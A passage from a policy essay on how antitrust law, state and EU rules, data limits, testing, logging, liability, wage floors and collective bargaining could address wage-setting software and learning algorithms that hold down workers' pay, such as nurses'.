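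The next administration remained interested in algorithms. Steptoe's *DOJ Doubles Down on Algorithmic Collusion* describes a speech in which a senior DOJ official, Roger Alford, endorsed the earlier enforcement actions and warned of "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which software runs a cartel without human involvement.

Prosecutors would struggle to bring such a case. In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, the DOJ's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, said that cases over shared software depend on whether the competitors agreed with each other, and he cited the dismissals of both hotel cases. The Third Circuit reversed one of those dismissals two months later, but only because it found the alleged agreement plausible, and it still required an agreement.

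Glad also considered whether a large language model could be the hub of a conspiracy. He noted that most AI providers train their models on what users type in unless the user opts out. If competitors enter confidential data knowing that it may shape each other's answers, the model could become a hub. Two hospitals would therefore take a legal risk by pasting their pay scales into the same chatbot. The economic effect would probably be small, because one hospital's figures are a tiny part of the training data and could influence the other's answers only after the model's next round of training.

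Glad's test for intent is whether a firm knowingly used a system to do what it could not lawfully do directly. The test covers a manager who has software carry out a wage-fixing deal, but not two hospitals whose programs separately learned to hold down pay, because tacit collusion is lawful.

The DOJ also pays people who report cartels. In January 2026, it announced its first such reward, $1 million for information that led to bid-rigging charges in online used-car auctions. Glad expects rewards to work well against shared software because many people know how it works, including the engineers who built it and the staff who sold it. An insider might hand over an email in which two hospitals agreed to switch off experience replay. But if the hospitals never agreed on anything, an engineer who noticed wages falling would have no crime to report.

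### State and European laws

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. It defines price to include "compensation paid to an employee or independent contractor for services provided". The law bars anyone from using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends.

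The law does not define coercion, as Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) points out. A vendor that cuts off hospitals for overriding its recommendations might be coercing them. But in Harrington and Ortner's model, a vendor does this even though its software leaves the average price at the competitive level. The rule could penalize a fairly harmless vendor and miss one whose clients willingly follow low pay recommendations without any agreement. Lawmakers originally planned to ban pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but they dropped the idea. That ban would have covered the second vendor if it pooled its clients' payroll data.

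AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California antitrust law. Workers must allege a plausible conspiracy, but they no longer need to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could matter a good deal in software cases, because workers usually can't see the software's settings or the companies' emails about them until discovery.

AB 325 doesn't cover two hospitals that develop their pay-setting programs separately, because they have no common algorithm. If both bought the same learning program and each hospital's copy used the other's posted wages, the program might count as common, but workers would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* criticizes AB 325 for targeting only explicit collusion through shared pricing.

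Most other state proposals address pay that software tailors to each worker. According to the National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Seek to Regulate Employer Use of AI for Wage Decisions* (2026), lawmakers in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois introduced bills on AI and pay in 2025, and New York and Maryland followed in January 2026. The bills' stated aims are to prevent discrimination and to tell workers how software affects their pay.

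The Colorado General Assembly passed *House Bill 26-1210* (2026), which would have stopped employers from using data about a worker's online behavior, personal characteristics or biometrics to set their wage. Employers could still have paid more for seniority or performance if they explained what data they used. Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill in June 2026. He objected that it would cover any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage, and that it would punish lower prices as well as higher ones, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026).

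A ban like Colorado's would limit each employer's power, because a program could no longer search for the lowest pay each nurse would accept. But it might help employers collude tacitly, since uniform pay makes poaching less tempting and is easier for rivals to monitor. A state that bans tailored pay would have more reason to watch for coordination.

California passed a law on workplace software in September 2026. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to the text on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation (*SB 947*, 2026). The law doesn't regulate pay, but an analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier version would also have restricted the use of individual workers' data to set pay.

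The European Union's Platform Work Directive is more directly relevant. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems that affect their earnings, including the price of individual tasks, and must regularly evaluate how the systems' decisions affect them. But each platform evaluates only its own systems. EU competition law has the same gap as US law. It bans agreements and "concerted practices," but *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) notes that it still lets a firm take its competitors' likely behavior into account.

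| Rule | Status | Shared pay tools | Separate learning programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOJ and FTC guidelines | Published 2025, not binding | Covered if employers agree or harmfully exchange data | Only with evidence of a shared understanding |
| AB 325 | In force | Covered if there is conspiracy or coercion | Not covered |
| Colorado's pay bill | Vetoed | Tailored pay only | Tailored pay only |
| SB 947 | From July 2027 | No rule on setting pay | No rule on setting pay |
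| Platform Work Directive | National laws due December 2026 | Disclosure and review at each platform | Disclosure and review at each platform |

### Limits on data and on learning

The most developed proposal is to restrict the data that competitors pool, and RealPage's settlement is a possible model. Besides the 12-month age limit on rental data, it bars the company from reporting rents for any area smaller than a state, according to Glad. Suppose a pay vendor had to follow the same rules in a state with 100 hospitals of equal size. If one hospital raised nurses' pay by $2, the statewide average would rise by 2 cents, and the vendor couldn't use that figure until a year later, so the data could hardly help a rival respond to the raise.

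Employers that rely on old data without adjusting it can underpay, though. If nurses earn $40 an hour and their pay is growing by 4 percent a year, last year's figure is about $38.50. Vendors could partly avoid this by using public statistics to adjust old figures for general wage growth. Cullen and colleagues also found that access to benchmarks raised pay in lower-skill jobs, so very strict limits on access could hurt some of the workers they are meant to protect.

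Limiting the data that pay-setting programs can use, such as by banning the use of rivals' posted wages, would do little to stop programs that learn separately from holding down wages. Hiding this kind of information made little difference in the wage simulation by Dawid and colleagues, although it did make language models charge less.

Regulators could also set rules for how programs learn. Wages in that simulation collapsed only without experience replay, so a regulator could require replay. But the evidence comes from a single simulated market, and a language model has no replay setting to switch on. A rule about one technique could also soon become useless as employers moved to other software.

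Chen proposes regulating broader features of pricing systems, such as what data they use, how firmly they commit to a strategy and what role a third party plays. She argues that algorithms can harm competition in ways that look nothing like collusion, so regulators who look only for collusion will miss these harms. The earlier example of fast pricing rules fits her argument, since both employers paid less without colluding. Limiting how quickly software may react could remove that effect. It probably wouldn't stop patient employers from colluding, because on the circle even a very slow response can be enough to deter a raise.

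### Testing programs against rivals

A regulator could also require vendors to test programs together before employers use them. The tester would set up a market with a known competitive wage, such as the circle, and run each program against a copy of itself, then against other programs. The programs that Dawid and colleagues trained without replay would fail the first test, although each would probably pass a review on its own.

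The number of tests grows quickly with the number of products. If products can also be tested against themselves, 20 products make 210 possible pairs and 1,540 possible groups of three. A computer could run that many simulations, but each product also has settings, which add more combinations. A language model's prices can depend heavily on the wording of its prompt, so testing the model would give little information about how it would behave for an employer that writes its own instructions.

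Certification would require a program to pass such tests before it could be sold, or at least give passing programs a label that careful employers could look for. It would encourage vendors to fix obvious problems, including programs that collude with their own copies. But a vendor could design its program to behave well in the test market, and a program that keeps learning may change after it passes, as the delayed rise in German gasoline margins suggests. Certificates would therefore need to expire, and someone would have to repeat the tests with the versions and settings that employers use.

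Regulators would also have to decide what counts as failing the test. If they look only for programs that punish a rival for raising wages, they will pass programs that keep wages low because they never learned to pay more. A limit on how far wages may fall below the competitive level in the test market would catch both kinds, and regulators would not have to work out what a neural network is doing.

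### Logs, monitors and a register of users

Glad argues that software makes cartels easier to investigate, because automated bids, queries to language models and changes of settings all leave records. This is true only if companies keep the records and the records contain the right information. The regret audit described in the previous section needs the probability that the program assigned to each possible wage, which employers have no reason to store for ordinary payroll. A rule could require employers to log these probabilities along with the wages and the number of workers who accepted, and the extra storage would cost little.

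An investigator would need logs from all the competing employers, and the logs should go to a regulator rather than the public. If hospitals could read each other's logs, they would learn exactly how a rival's program reacts to a raise. Colorado's bill carried some of this risk because it would have required employers to explain to workers how their algorithms use data, and a worker can pass that explanation on to a competitor.

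A monitor can inspect a system that outsiders can't see. RealPage has to accept a court-appointed monitor, but only because of a lawsuit, and that monitor follows one vendor. A monitor for a local labor market would have to follow every large employer there, whatever software each one uses. Monitoring every market this way would be expensive, so regulators would probably have to concentrate on towns and occupations with only two or three large employers.

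A cheaper first step would be a register of which pay tools each employer uses and when it adopted them. Economists still lack a before-and-after study of wages at competing employers, largely because they don't have this information. States are already moving toward disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports that Colorado's revised AI law will require employers to notify workers about the AI tools that guide hiring, promotion and firing. If similar notices covered pay and named the product, workers and researchers could see when all the hospitals in a town were using the same tool.

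### Liability without an agreement

Employers would have a stronger reason to check their software if they had to pay for the harm it did. On the circle, an employer earns 748.8 more per period at the collusive wage than at the competitive one. If regulators caught one case in four, they would have to fine the employer about 3,000 for every period of collusion to offset that gain on average.

It is hard to say what the employer did wrong. A hospital that bought standard software, never contacted its rival and did not know the competitive wage can argue that it could not have prevented the outcome. One answer is to judge each employer by its own conduct and hold it liable if its program repeatedly failed to raise wages when doing so would have been profitable. To prove this, an investigator would again need to know how much workers add to revenue.

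Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that courts could use existing law by treating tacit collusion between algorithms as an agreement. In his view, tacit collusion is usually tolerated because it is hard to prove and remedy, but these reasons don't apply to software, because experts can test a program and a judge can order a firm to use a different one.

Sethi proposes a different test for each of three situations. If programmers wrote a collusive rule into the software, experts could find it by reading the code. If separate programs learned to collude, experts could run them in a simulated market to see whether they consistently arrive at a reward-punishment strategy. If firms share a vendor, courts could check whether its clients' average price rises as more firms adopt its algorithm, as in Harrington's test.

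Only the second test applies to separate learning agents, and it is also the least certain. As the previous section explained, programs can appear to punish a rival when they aren't, and they can hold down pay without any punishment.

Fisher's proposal in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* (2026) is narrower. Fisher, a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, wants courts to make tacit agreements easier to prove and to ban the joint use of tools that raise prices above the competitive level. He draws on an old argument by the judge Richard Posner that a firm makes an offer when it raises its price, and its rivals accept by matching the increase. Critics replied that judges had no sensible remedy. Fisher answers that they can order firms to stop using a shared tool. In a labor market, such an order would free employers to set pay separately again, but it wouldn't help where each employer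 had its own program.

Both proposals could have serious consequences for firms that did not know what their software was doing. People who agree to fix wages can go to prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove that they knew it was a crime. Sethi argues that courts should not require proof of intent before finding an agreement, but a hospital that bought ordinary software is a poor target for criminal charges. Courts or lawmakers could reduce this problem by first ordering such a firm to change its software and penalizing it only if it refuses.

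The FTC might also be able to act, because it can challenge "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. Sethi doubts that this power extends to firms that merely behave alike. Workers couldn't bring such cases themselves, so they would depend on the agency's priorities.

### The case against new rules

Gardner and Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, argue that existing law is enough. They think courts rightly protected hotels that used software without pooling private data, and that the RealPage case shows enforcers can already stop firms that do pool it. They concede that a settlement binds only the parties and that a later administration could take a different view. Both examples involve a shared vendor, so they don't show that existing law can deal with programs that learn separately.

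They also point out that pricing programs collude only under particular conditions, above all when a few firms face no new competitors. The simulations partly support this. Collusion weakened but persisted in Calvano's market when a competitor came and went, and it disappeared in the wage market when there were more employers. But many towns have only one or two hospitals, so the objection is a good reason to focus oversight on small markets, not to abandon it.

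New rules could also reduce the help that software gives small companies. Gardner and Londoño attribute the claim that software helps them to the International Center for Law and Economics, another group skeptical of regulation. Limits on pooled data could hurt small employers most, because a new clinic can't learn as much from its own payroll as a large hospital chain can. A rule that still allowed public data and older averages would preserve much of the benefit.

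Their preferred remedy is to make it easier for new firms to enter a market, which they consider more efficient than investigating companies. One barrier they cite is zoning rules that keep landlords from building. New employers would help workers too, but a town can't add a hospital quickly, so making it easier for workers to leave their jobs may be faster. The DOJ and FTC guidelines list contract clauses that can prevent this, such as those that forbid people from working for a competitor or require them to repay training costs when they quit. In the running example, if removing such clauses raised the elasticity of labor supply from 2 to 3, the competitive wage would rise from $20 to $22.50.

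### Raising pay whatever the cause

A wage floor works without anyone having to prove why pay is low. The table uses the running example, in which each worker adds $30 an hour and the number of people willing to work is proportional to the wage.

| Wage floor | Wage if employers compete | Wage if employers collude | Workers per employer if they collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $15 | 75 |
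| $18 | $20 | $18 | 90 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 | 100 |
| $24 | $24 | $24 | 120 |

A wage floor of $18 undoes most of the damage from collusion and has no effect if employers are competing. A floor of $24 also reduces the power each employer has on its own. In both cases, employment rises under collusion because more people want to work at the higher wage and employers still profit from hiring them. Above $30, employers lose money on each hire because a worker costs more than he or she brings in. Real workers and employers vary, so a floor that suits one hospital could force another to cut staff.

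The general minimum wage is too low to help a nurse who earns $38 an hour instead of $42. A government could set a separate floor for nurses, but to choose the right level it would need to know roughly how much they add to revenue, which investigators also struggle to find out. A floor can also give employers an obvious wage to settle on, as Sharma found among Indian garment makers. It could then lower nurses' pay, for example if competing hospitals that had been paying $20 an hour all moved to an $18 floor.

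Collective bargaining puts the wage in a contract, which prevents a program from lowering it later. Negotiators can also adapt pay to a particular hospital and ask for information about its software. California lawmakers treat bargaining as a partial substitute for regulation. SB 947 doesn't apply to workers whose union contract explicitly waives it, covers their pay and conditions, and protects them from algorithmic management.

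A union that represents nurses at both hospitals can compare their pay and demand a raise from each. This would counter low wages whether they came from collusion, a vendor's mistake or each hospital's own power over wages. The hospitals could easily monitor the resulting pay scale, but neither could pay less than it sets. But many workers whose pay already depends on software can't use this approach. Ride-hailing drivers in the US, for example, usually work as independent contractors, and they risk breaking antitrust law if they agree among themselves on what to charge.
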